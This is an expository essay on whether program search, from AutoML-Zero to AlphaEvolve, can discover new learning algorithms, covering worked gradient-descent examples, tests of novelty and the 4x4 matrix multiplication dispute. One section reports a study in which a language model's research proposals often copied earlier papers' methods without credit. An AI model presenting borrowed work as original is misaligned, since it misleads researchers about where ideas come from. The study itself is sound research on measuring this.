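# Can Open-Ended Program Search Discover New Learning Algorithms?

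## What does it mean to search for a learning algorithm?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that improves a model from data or experience. It may specify how the model makes predictions, how the model changes after each example, or both. People devised nearly all the learning algorithms in common use, through a mix of mathematics and trial and error. Since the 1980s, a smaller line of research has tried to automate this work through program search, in which a computer generates many candidate programs from simple operations, scores each one automatically, and keeps or alters the best.

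The best-known results of open-ended program search are rediscoveries of methods that people had already published. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a limit of the approach or just its early stage. The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress, because some forecasters assume that AI systems will invent better ways to train AI systems.

### A learning algorithm in four lines

Suppose a program has to predict taxi fares from distance. Its model is a single number, the weight *w*, and it predicts that a trip of *x* kilometres costs *w* times *x* euros. It has one example to learn from, a trip of 2 kilometres that cost 6 euros. The right weight is 3, but the program starts with a weight of 0 and needs a rule for changing it to 3.

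The usual rule is gradient descent. It requires a measure of how wrong the prediction is, the loss, which here can be half the squared error: ½(*wx* − *y*)², where *y* is the true fare. The gradient is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if the weight went up slightly. In this case it equals (*wx* − *y*)*x*. Each step moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient, and a setting called the learning rate scales the size of the move. A learning rate of 0.1 gives these first three steps:

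| Step | Weight before | Predicted fare | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −12 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −7.2 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 3.84 | −4.32 | 2.352 |

Every step closes 40% of the remaining gap. As a program, with *p* for the prediction and *a* for the learning rate, the learning part is short:

```
e = y - p      # error
s = a * e      # scale by the learning rate
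d = s * x      # change to the weight
w = w + d      # update
```

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project that searched for whole learning algorithms from basic mathematics, also counts four learning instructions for a linear predictor.

Large neural networks have billions of weights in many layers, and finding the gradient for all of them requires another procedure, backpropagation. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, computing how much each weight contributed to that error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, stressed that backpropagation lets a network create useful new features, which earlier, simpler methods did not do.

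The optimizer is the part of the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest one is plain gradient descent. *Why Momentum Really Works* describes momentum as a small change that gives gradient descent a short-term memory. The optimizer keeps a running total *z*, replaces it at each step with β*z* plus the new gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate times *z*. With β at 0.5, the weight in the taxi program reaches 2.52 after two steps, compared with 1.92 under the plain rule. On the third step it overshoots to 3.372 and must later come back. Momentum is useful on problems with many weights, where the loss falls steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. AdamW, the human-designed optimizer that was long the standard for neural networks, adds more bookkeeping of this kind.

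### The search loop

The four lines above are one of a great many candidate programs that a program search could produce. The search builds candidates from primitive operations, or primitives, which are basic steps such as subtracting two numbers or adding two vectors. The primitives and the limits on a program's form determine the search space, the set of all programs the search could produce.

The search generates candidate programs, runs each on a learning problem, and automatically computes a score called fitness. It then alters the high scorers and scores the altered programs the same way. In evolutionary search, the alterations are random. A typical version draws a handful of programs from a population, copies the best one, changes one instruction in the copy, and discards the oldest program in the population to make room. Some versions also use crossover, which combines pieces of two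 parent programs.

A single change to a program can do a lot of damage. Raising the taxi program's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11 mildly improves the result, moving the weight after three steps from 2.352 to about 2.473. But changing the minus sign in the first line to a plus makes the weight go 1.2, 2.88, 5.232 and keep growing without limit. The broken and correct programs have the same weight after one step, so a test that stopped there would rank them equal.

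Training a large network for every candidate rule would take too much compute, so researchers score candidates on a proxy task, a small problem that stands in for the large one. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Radi and Poli used the exclusive-or problem, in which a network must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each candidate from 20 random starting points, and its fitness was the number of runs in which the network learned the task. Rules that failed all 20 runs received a fraction of a point based on the size of their errors, so the search could still rank them.

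The standard baseline is random search, which draws programs independently, keeps the best, and never builds on a partial success. Researchers can also warm-start a search from a known good algorithm instead of from empty programs. The search that produced the optimizer Lion began this way, but it still had to evaluate 30,000 candidates in a single run, according to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

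Language-model-guided search, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keeps the loop but has a language model write or edit the candidates instead of changing them at random. Meta-learning drops the explicit program and trains a system, often a neural network, to act as the learning rule for other systems. The result is a set of numbers that nobody can read as a formula. Goldie and colleagues use "meta-learning" more broadly, for all of these methods, including symbolic search.

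### What "open-ended" refers to

A machine can automate a little or a lot of the design of a learning algorithm. A machine that tries learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the taxi program is tuning a setting, and the algorithm stays as its designer wrote it. A machine that picks between plain gradient descent and momentum is choosing among known parts. Much AutoML (automated machine learning) research does this at a large scale, for instance by assembling networks from layers that experts designed. A machine that writes the algorithm itself has to produce the four lines, or other lines that no designer had in mind.

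Open-ended search here means a search that writes the algorithm itself, without a fixed form for the result, instead of only filling slots in a human design. Real and Liang (2020), in a Google research blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, compare it to building a house from bricks instead of prefabricated rooms. Bricks allow new designs, but there are vastly more ways to combine them badly. Real and colleagues point out that search is so much easier when the parts are already good that random search often does nearly as well as more sophisticated methods.

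Searches for learning algorithms differ in how much they can change, and many that sound open-ended keep the central part fixed. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evolutionary search in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has typically targeted individual components and left the update rule unchanged.

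Artificial-life researchers use "open-ended" in another sense, to describe a process that never stops innovating. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a weak form, in which interesting novelty appears for a while and then stops, from a strong form that would still be producing it after a million years. The paper reported that no algorithm came close to the strong form. A search could find a new learning algorithm without being open-ended in this sense, as long as it left the form of its programs free.

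### The first attempts

The most ambitious version of the idea is an early one, Schmidhuber's (1987) thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, and that a system should therefore learn its own methods of learning. He proposed that the system apply its strategies to themselves, so that better strategies could evolve from simple ones. In the retrospective *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) described part of this work as genetic programming (the evolutionary search of programs) applied to itself, with one level improving the search, another improving the improver, and so on. He conceded in the thesis that his experiments had shown no concrete case of self-reference and that the machines of the day were far too small.

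Others took on the narrower task of finding a rule that trains an ordinary network, without changing the search procedure itself. *The Evolution of Learning* (Chalmers, 1990) evolved rules for single-layer networks. Every rule used the same formula, which calculated the change to a weight from four local quantities and their six pairwise products. Evolution set the ten coefficients and an overall scale, which together took 35 bits. One of the evolved rules was the delta rule, a known method that, like the taxi update, makes a change proportional to the input times the error. Chalmers had made sure that the formula could express the delta rule, and acknowledged that critics might say this built in the answer.

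In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994), Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier used genetic programming to search for the form of a learning rule, including its number of parameters. Their earlier work had fixed the form in advance and searched only for the coefficients. The best rule they found outperformed backpropagation on their set of tasks, but it closely resembled backpropagation. A bibliographer's note on the paper describes it as backpropagation with the derivative cubed. Radi and Poli thought the resemblance unsurprising because the search had been given only the components of backpropagation, and they added that the test problem was very specific.

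Their own search had a harder target, a rule for training networks whose units switch abruptly between 0 and 1. Backpropagation cannot train these networks because the slope it relies on is zero almost everywhere. After runs averaging ten days of computer time, they obtained a rule that succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five small problems. Its output layer again used the delta rule, but its hidden-layer rule was, by their account, new to the literature. They left open whether it would work more generally. The early work therefore went slightly beyond rediscovering known rules, but the problems were so small that the importance of its successes is hard to judge.

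### Three views of the ceiling

Radi and Poli credit Chalmers with noticing a dilemma in how to encode learning rules. An encoding that can express complicated rules makes the search space huge, but one restricted to bring a rule like backpropagation within reach builds the designer's prejudices into the search. The later dispute is largely about whether anything can reduce this tradeoff.

One pessimistic view is that search from primitives can find only fairly simple programs. Woodward and Bai (2009), in *Why evolution is not a good paradigm for program induction*, argue that evolution works in nature because genetic code tolerates change, whereas computer code does not. The taxi program with the flipped sign is an example. Crossover is also a problem, because a fragment of code that made sense in one program usually lacks its context in another. They found no evolved program in the literature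 with more than two nested loops, and they regarded this as a "glass ceiling". A learning algorithm that goes over the data repeatedly, visits each example and updates each layer already needs three. The searches that do find learning algorithms tend to avoid the problem because their designers supply loops by hand, as AutoML-Zero's did with the loop over training examples. The argument is strongest against random edits to program text, which Woodward and Bai were considering, and applies much less to searches that edit programs in other ways.

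Others expect search to find more as computing power grows. Real and Liang granted in 2020 that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms", but expected better hardware and more efficient search to allow larger search spaces and better results. Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) argues more generally for automating the design of AI. Researchers in computer vision designed features by hand for decades, until around 2012 they had enough data and computation to learn the whole system, and the learned systems performed better. Clune expects the same to happen to learning algorithms, and cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods that can use massive computation tend to do best in the long run. Darwinian evolution is also an existence proof, since it is an unintelligent procedure that produced the human mind.

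I would not lean too hard on that proof, and

Clune points out that natural evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, and that how to get its results with a feasible amount remains an open question. The vision systems learned by adjusting continuous weights, where a small change has a small effect. But Lehman and colleagues note that edits to code are discrete and often transform what a program does, so more computation may help program search far less than it helped vision.

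They argue that the ceiling depends on the prior, the probability that every search gives each program before testing it, which determines how soon the search tries that program. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that changing code character by character creates a combinatorial explosion, so most genetic programming "bakes in" useful assumptions, for example by inserting whole if/else blocks. A language model trained on human programming offers a much richer prior. Lehman and colleagues tested this on a short function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd. They planted up to five bugs, four misnamed variables and a wrong modulus, and measured how often a single edit fixed them all. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed with each added bug, and with all five it failed in 100,000 attempts. A language model with 300 million parameters,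 trained on programmers' recorded changes to code, could fix all five at once.

Inventing a learning rule is much harder than repairing a textbook function, and a prior learned from human code presumably favours the kinds of program that humans write. Lehman and colleagues partly agree, and expect conventional genetic programming to keep an advantage when the target is far from anything in the model's training data. But starting from one mediocre hand-made design, their system generated hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots, a domain absent from the model's original training. Goldie and colleagues searched for learning algorithms themselves, and found that language models could produce effective rules for reinforcement learning after testing tens of candidates, where symbolic evolution needs thousands, as long as the search started from a good existing algorithm.

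Interest has shifted heavily towards this approach. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) calls algorithm discovery by language models the fastest-growing part of its field and cites a catalogue of more than 180 papers. However, the field includes all kinds of algorithms, such as bin-packing heuristics.

The three views imply different results if a search that makes random edits to programs built from elementary mathematics gets a thousand times the computing power. If computation is the bottleneck, unfamiliar learning rules should start to appear. If Woodward and Bai are right, the search should find more short programs of the familiar kind. If the prior is the bottleneck, most of the extra computation will be wasted until something changes the order in which the search tries its candidates.

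## What would count as a genuinely new learning algorithm?

To decide between those predictions, we need a way to tell a new rule from a familiar one, but people who argue about this often mean different things by "new". They may mean that the rule is missing from the published literature, that it behaves unlike any published rule, or that it depends little on what the designers built into the search. A rule may have none of these properties and still train networks better than anything else available.

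### Six tests that can disagree

The most obvious test is whether anyone has published the rule before. A program of twenty random instructions would almost certainly pass, though it would almost certainly be useless. The test is also hard to apply, because the same rule can appear in different notation. The momentum optimizer described earlier keeps a running total of gradients, *z* = β*z* + *g*. Another common version keeps a running average, *m* = β*m* + (1 − β)*g*. The two produce identical weights at every step if the second version's learning rate is 1/(1 − β) times as large. In the taxi program with β at 0.5, the running total with a learning rate of 0.1 and the running average with a rate of 0.2 both reach 2.52 after two steps.

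It therefore makes sense to compare what rules do as well as how they are written. AutoML-Zero automated this kind of comparison by running each candidate for ten training steps and ten validation steps on fixed examples, then truncating its predictions and converting them into a short fingerprint. A candidate whose fingerprint matched an earlier one received the earlier score, which made the search four times faster. The same method could compare a discovery with a library of published rules, although ten steps would miss unusual behavior that first appears at the thousandth step.

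A difference in behaviour makes an algorithm new only if retuning the known rule's settings cannot remove it. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.11 behaves differently from gradient descent with a rate of 0.1, but it is not a new algorithm.

A rule can pass both of these tests and still come almost entirely from choices made by the people who set up the search. For example, Bengio and colleagues' cubed-derivative rule differs from ordinary backpropagation in more than its settings, but their search could use only backpropagation's components. The inputs to check are the primitives, the starting program, the form imposed on candidates and, when a language model writes the candidates, its training text.

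We also need to ask whether the rule is any good, since a gain over a badly tuned baseline may come only from the difference in tuning. In the taxi program, momentum got closer to the right weight in two steps than plain gradient descent did, but plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 reaches the right weight, 3, exactly in a single step.

Even a real gain may not carry over to other problems. The rule "add 3 to the weight" also solves the taxi problem in one step, but it doesn't work for any other fare. A search that scores candidates on a few small tasks can find rules that are overfitted in less obvious ways, so researchers need to test a discovery on tasks the search didn't use.

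The most demanding test is whether the discovery contains a principle that other people can use. Backpropagation does, since anyone who understands it can apply it to network designs its inventors never considered. A meta-learned rule stored as thousands of numbers could fail this test even if it passed all the others.

Which tests matter depends on the question. If a search rediscovered a forgotten rule from 1992 that halved the cost of training, the rule would not be new, but it would speed up AI progress as much as a new one. A forecaster should therefore care most about the size of the gain and how widely it holds, while someone asking whether machines can invent should care more about the earlier literature and what the search was given.

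### Boden's and Koza's criteria

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the mind that has them (psychological creativity) from ideas that are new to the world (historical creativity). A search that rediscovers gradient descent, starting from basic arithmetic operations, is at most psychologically creative.

Boden (1998), in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas: combining familiar ideas, exploring the possibilities of an existing conceptual space, and transforming the space so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, holds that AI can model all three. The optimizer Lion seems to be an example of combination, because it uses momentum together with the older practice of using only the sign of an update.

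Boden's categories are hard to apply to program search because they don't specify which space to use. AutoML-Zero's space contains every program that its 65 operations can form within a fixed outline. Anything the search finds was already in that space, so finding it is exploration, even if the result is backpropagation. Relative to the learning rules that people knew in 1950, however, backpropagation would be a transformation. Two people can therefore classify the same result differently without disagreeing about any fact.

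They also don't measure how good an idea is. Boden predicted in 1998 that generating ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. Program search has automated part of the evaluation, but its fitness scores measure performance, not novelty.

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, took a more practical approach with eight criteria for calling a machine's result "human-competitive". A result needs to meet only one, such as matching or improving on a past patent, being publishable as a new scientific result, or equalling the latest human solution to a long-standing problem. *Definition of “Human-Competitive”*, from Koza's company Genetic Programming Inc., requires a result to earn the label independently of having been produced by a machine.

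Several of the criteria can be met by rediscovery. A result qualifies if it matches something that scientists accepted as new when it first appeared. By this standard, a search that finds backpropagation today is human-competitive, because backpropagation was publishable in 1986. *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* lists 21 results that match earlier patents and only 2 that are patentable new inventions. Genetic Programming Inc. counts 11 of the 21 as infringing the earlier patent and 10 as doing the same job in a different way. In a 2010 review, Koza reported that most of the results duplicating a patented function were novel solutions, so the non-infringing share appears to have grown.

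Koza's criteria measure achievement but not how much of the answer the designers supplied. That omission matters for *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, in which Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched for a better version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They started from a human-made mathematical framework in which every algorithm has theoretical guarantees, and used evolution to shape one function inside it. They then studied the learned function and wrote a short formula that approximates it. The formula beat PPO on simulated robots, although the search had used only one task, and Lu and colleagues argue that it meets four of Koza's criteria. The result is good evidence of a gain, of wider use and of a principle people could extract, but weak evidence for open-ended search, because people designed the framework and wrote the final formula.

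### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The most disputed recent claim that a machine found something new is about a method for multiplying matrices. Although the method is not a learning algorithm, its mathematics is exact enough that we can apply most of the tests properly.

A 4-by-4 matrix is a grid of 16 numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two of them computes each of the 16 entries in the result from four products, which takes 64 multiplications in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the grid of blocks, and again each time two blocks are multiplied, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

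In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a scheme with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. The dispute is over the company's description of Strassen's scheme as the previous best "in this setting".

Shmuel Winograd had a 48-multiplication method in 1968. It uses this identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has more multiplications than the left, but a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so the method can compute each once and reuse it across a whole row or column. Each of the 16 entries then needs two new products, or 32 in all, and the reusable products add 8 for each matrix, for a total of 48. *Matrix multiplication update*, a post on a mathematics blog, calls this method little known.

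In 1970, Abraham Waksman reduced the number of multiplications needed for two 4-by-4 matrices to 46. According to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the Maple algebra software, his method works wherever one can divide by 2. Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, removed the need for division. Rosowski's method multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices, with *n* even, using *n*(*n*² + 2*n* − 1)/2 multiplications, which is 46 when *n* is 4. Both methods work for complex numbers. Anyone whose only goal is to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with as few multiplications as possible has therefore had a better method than AlphaEvolve's since 1970.

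However, these methods rely on commutativity, the fact that *ab* equals *ba*. Multiplying out Winograd's identity produces b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method fails when the entries are themselves blocks. Strassen's method never swaps the order, so it can split a huge matrix into blocks, split those blocks again, and save multiplications at every level. DeepMind meant this setting, where going from 49 to 48 multiplications lowers the growth in the number of operations from about *n*^2.807 to *n*^2.7925.

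AlphaEvolve was not the first to reach 48 in that setting either. *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* (Kaporin, 2024) reported a complex scheme with 48 multiplications that does not need commutativity. The journal accepted the paper in May 2024, a year before DeepMind's announcement. Kaporin found the scheme numerically, and a second paper, *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, cites a check that was exact only up to rounding error. Mathematicians still treat the scheme as valid, but Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first one. Kaporin's title doesn't mention matrix multiplication, which may help explain why people missed the paper.

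AlphaEvolve found a different scheme from Kaporin's with the same number of multiplications. Mathematicians regard two schemes as equivalent if a change of coordinates turns one into the other, much as two versions of momentum are equivalent after rescaling the learning rate. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme and leaves only fractions. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) proves that no change of coordinates can do this for Kaporin's scheme, so the two are not equivalent. Even if Kaporin's papers were in the language model's training text, AlphaEvolve did not simply copy Kaporin's scheme.

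| Year | Method | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Winograd | 48 | No | None |
| 1969 | Strassen, used twice | 49 | Yes | None |
| 1970 | Waksman | 46 | No | Division by 2 |
| 2019 | Rosowski | 46 | No | None |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system | 47 | Yes | Only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2024 | Kaporin | 48 | Yes | Complex numbers |
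| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Yes | Complex numbers, division by 2 |
| 2025 | Dumas and colleagues, from AlphaEvolve's | 48 | Yes | Division by 2 |

The practical gain is small so far. The Maple post lists 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's scheme before any optimization, against 132 in an optimized version of Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues reduced the extra work to 315 operations. With a further change of representation, they brought the total for large matrices to about 7*n*^2.7925, compared with about 5*n*^2.807 for the best versions of Strassen's method. On those leading terms alone, the new scheme would do less arithmetic only for matrices with more than six billion rows. Its growth rate is also not a record for small schemes. Rosowski cites an older scheme by Alexey Smirnov, for multiplying a 3-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-6 matrix, that gives *n*^2.7743.

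AlphaEvolve's scheme does better as a basis for further work. Dumas and two colleagues showed that symmetry generates all 48 of its products from just two, and followed up with *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). But they note that little is known about where such symmetries come from, so nobody has yet extracted a general principle. AlphaEvolve did find a new scheme, and it proved more adaptable than the one a human had published a year earlier, but the original claim that it was the first to beat Strassen after 56 years does not hold up.

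### Borrowed ideas that look new

If experts can overlook an earlier matrix scheme even though a single number summarises its result, they can presumably overlook earlier machine-learning methods too. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how often this happens with research ideas written by language models. They asked 13 experts to examine 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 36 of them as new proposals on topics the experts knew. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had used to showcase their systems.

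The experts were told to assume plagiarism and look for the source. They scored each document from 1, completely original, to 5, a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers to confirm the overlap. With their confirmation, seven documents scored 5 and five scored 4, together 24% of the 50 documents. Including cases where the researchers could not be reached, the share was 36%. Only two documents scored 1.

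In one of the confirmed cases, the "resonance graph" was what an existing paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix." The case came from a project whose expert reviewers had judged machine-written proposals to be more novel than human ones. Those reviewers were scoring novelty and feasibility, and had no particular reason to look for a source.

The 24% figure has weaknesses. The model is old by now, and telling experts to expect plagiarism may have made them too ready to see it. In four cases, the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. More seriously, the experts did not score human proposals the same way. Many human proposals also lean heavily on two or three earlier papers, so the study cannot establish that machines borrow more than people do.

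Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, then tested whether software could detect the copying. Language models recognised the match about 89% of the time when given both the proposal and its source. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for one model and 69% for the other. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it received. Finding the right paper is the hard part, so how much a claim of "we found no earlier work" supports novelty depends on the quality of the search.

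### How much rediscovery proves

People also reinvent algorithms, including backpropagation. Engineers working on control problems used its central idea in the early 1960s. In 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method for computing derivatives backwards through a program, and in a 1974 thesis Paul Werbos proposed using it in models that learn. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at versions for neural networks around 1985, shortly before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous. Reinventing the method doesn't show that the later inventors lacked ability. A machine that reaches backpropagation without being given it has done something that took capable people considerable effort.

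This is a fair reply to anyone who treats rediscovery as failure. Rediscoveries are also common because good ideas that are easy to reach tend to have been found already. But the argument holds only if the machine reached the idea independently, as Linnainmaa did, and the designers of a program search usually know the answer before they start.

Designers' knowledge of existing algorithms can shape a search even if nobody cheats. Suppose one program in a trillion solves a problem. Real and colleagues found good algorithms to be that rare even for a trivial task. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so picking out a solution takes about 40 yes-or-no choices. Each design decision that halves the space while keeping the known answer inside it makes one of those choices. Ten such decisions leave about a thousandth of the space to search. The designers may also adjust the tasks and settings after each failed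 run and stop when something familiar appears. They will recognise a familiar rule more readily than an equally good strange one.

AutoML-Zero reduced the bias towards known algorithms but did not remove it. Real and colleagues allowed mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and excluded derivatives and machine learning concepts, so the choice did not depend on which algorithm they hoped to find. But they fixed the outline of every program as a setup, a prediction and a learning step. In the experiment that rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, they also used data labelled by other neural networks, which made a neural network a natural solution. They then moved to real images and a larger set of operations, specifically to reduce this bias.

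A rediscovery therefore deserves credit for the part that the search worked out by itself. The cleanest test would be to fix the primitives, tasks and computing budget first, and then see whether the search finds a method that people publish only later. For a language model, the equivalent is a method published after its training data ends. Even if the search found such a method after people had published it, the result would be strong evidence that the search can invent.

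### A checklist

| Question | Evidence needed for a yes |
|---|---|
| Is it absent from earlier work? | A search by specialists who expect to find a source, including under other names and in neighbouring fields |
| Does it behave differently? | No change of notation or settings turns a known method into it |
| Did the search do the work? | A list of what the designers supplied, and a result that does not follow closely from it |
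| Is it better? | A gain over baselines tuned with equal effort, counting all costs |
| Does it work elsewhere? | Tests on tasks, and at sizes, that played no part in the search |
| Can others build on it? | An explanation of why it works, or later methods that use the idea |

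## What has search from basic mathematics found, and at what cost?

AutoML-Zero is the central test of whether a search can build a whole learning algorithm from elementary mathematics. It found linear regression, gradient descent and a small neural network with backpropagation without being given any of them as components. Its least restricted runs each used 10,000 processor cores for about five days.

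### How AutoML-Zero builds and tests a program

Real and colleagues divided every candidate program into three functions. Setup runs once and puts starting values into memory. Predict receives the features of one example, such as the length of a taxi trip, and writes its prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. During training, Predict and Learn alternate, one example at a time. Afterwards, only Predict runs, and its errors on new examples determine the program's fitness. The taxi program's four lines are its Learn function, and its Predict function is a single multiplication.

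The memory is a small set of numbered slots. The main experiments used 8 slots for single numbers, 14 for vectors (lists of numbers) and 3 for matrices. Every slot starts at zero and keeps its contents from one example to the next. An instruction reads from one or two slots, applies an operation and writes the result to another slot. No slot is reserved for weights or a learning rate, so a program has weights only if it uses a slot that way.

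The 65 school-level operations include arithmetic, trigonometry, matrix multiplication, averages and random numbers. They do not include derivatives, so a program that uses a gradient has to compute it from sums and products.

Each core keeps its own population, usually of 100 to 1,000 programs. In each cycle of the loop described earlier, the search draws ten programs, copies the best one, and mutates the copy with 90% probability. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, rewrites a whole function at random, or changes one detail, such as a constant or the slot an instruction reads. Deletions are twice as likely as insertions, which keeps programs from growing needlessly. Because the search always discards the oldest program, even the best program is eventually removed, and only its descendants can remain.

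Real and colleagues put most of their engineering into speed. Their main test data came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs, and each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. They used a random projection to compress each photograph from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. One processor core could then evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second.

The speed was necessary. In trials with 1,000 cores and a shortened list of operations, the plain evolutionary search did not beat a simple neural network in any of 30 runs. Real and colleagues then let cores exchange programs, skipped duplicates, added handwritten-digit tasks and stopped weak programs early. With all four changes, 53% of runs beat the network. With 100 cores the share fell to 10%, and with 10 cores it was zero.

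### How rare working programs are

Real and colleagues first tested how hard the space is to search by using tasks that are trivial for a person who knows the method. Each example had eight features, and the correct answer was a weighted sum of them. A program counted as acceptable if it had lower error than a hand-written linear model trained with gradient descent. Random search found about one acceptable program in 10 million.

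Evolution was five times as efficient, but it still rarely succeeded. Each run tested 10,000 programs, so a success rate of one in two million programs means that about one run in 200 succeeded. Real and colleagues counted at most one success per run, which slightly understates evolution's advantage.

Evolution's advantage over random search grew on harder problems. Real and colleagues varied the task by adding a constant to the answer and by asking the search for either the whole algorithm or only its learning part. Acceptable programs could be as rare as one in 10¹². In their blog post, they reported that evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster than random search in such conditions. This is good evidence that partial solutions help, because copying the high scorers would gain nothing if a program had to be completely right before it scored any better.

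Real and colleagues measured both rarity figures in a simplified space. They allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and gave each function the same number of instructions as in that solution. For the linear task, Learn had four instructions, as in the taxi program. Working programs must be far rarer when a search can use all 65 operations and also has to find the right length.

### The rediscovered neural network

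The best-known result came from a harder problem, in which programs had to predict the outputs of a "teacher", a two-layer neural network with random weights. Random search could no longer find any solution. When the evolutionary search scored programs on a single teacher, it produced a program that contained that teacher's weights as constants and learned nothing. With up to 100 different teachers, no fixed set of weights could work for all of them, and the search produced a program that learns its weights.

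Here is that program in more readable notation, with *x* for the features and *y* for the correct answer:

```
Setup
  W = tiny random numbers      # first-layer weights
  u = small random numbers     # second-layer weights
  a = 4.1                      # learning rate

Predict
  h = W x                      # weighted sums, one per hidden unit
  r = max(0, h)                # replace negative sums by 0
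  p = r . u                    # prediction: weighted sum of r

Learn
  k = 1 where h > 0, else 0    # which hidden units were active
  e = y - p                    # error
  s = a * e                    # scale by the learning rate
  d = s * k                    # change to second-layer weights
  b = d * u                    # share of the error for each unit
  D = every b times every x    # change to first-layer weights
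  W = W + D                    # update first layer
  u = u + d                    # update second layer
```

Predict is the teacher's formula. Its middle line applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Learn contains backpropagation. It computes the error and scales it, exactly as the taxi program does. It then multiplies the scaled error by each hidden unit's second-layer weight to get that unit's share of the error, and sets the share to zero if the unit was inactive. Multiplying these shares by the inputs gives the correct gradient step for the first layer.

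The step for the second layer is approximate. The exact rule would multiply the scaled error by each unit's output, *r*, but the evolved program multiplies it by 1 for every active unit. If two active units have outputs of 0.5 and 2, exact gradient descent moves the second unit's weight four times as far as the first's, but the evolved program moves both equally. Each weight still moves in the right direction, since a ReLU's output is never negative. The approximation also saves an instruction, because the program uses *d* both as the change to the second layer and to compute the change to the first.

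This is an impressive result for random edits, but the search had a lot of help. Real and colleagues gave it the teacher's data and only the 14 operations that appear in a two-layer network with gradient descent. Predict had exactly three instructions and could use three operations, all of which the teacher's formula needs. Learn could use eight operations and had exactly nine instructions, the number the exact rule takes. The search started from random programs of these lengths. The search itself still had to arrange the Learn operations in a working order and connect them through the right memory slots.

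### A search with fewer hints

The next experiments removed most of this help. Real and colleagues replaced the teachers with real images, started from empty programs and let the search choose from 58 operations for each of Predict and Learn. Setup and Predict could each have up to 21 instructions, and Learn could have up to 45.

Ten thousand cores running for five days do about 137 years of single-core work. Real, Liang and colleagues said in a prize entry that one experiment evaluated a trillion programs. They ran 20 experiments, and in 13 of them the best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of image classes the search had not used.

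In a typical run, according to the blog post, linear models with fixed weights appeared first. A flawed form of gradient descent came next, which later mutations repaired. Improvements to both prediction and learning then accumulated.

Real and colleagues then took the best program from all the runs and tested it on full-size images. They tuned its constants for the larger task and gave two conventional models a tuning budget equal to everything spent on finding and tuning the evolved program. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

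| Images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 84.06 | 82.22 | 77.65 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12 | 85.14 | 59.58 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78 | 78.44 | 76.44 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60 | 98.21 | 97.90 |

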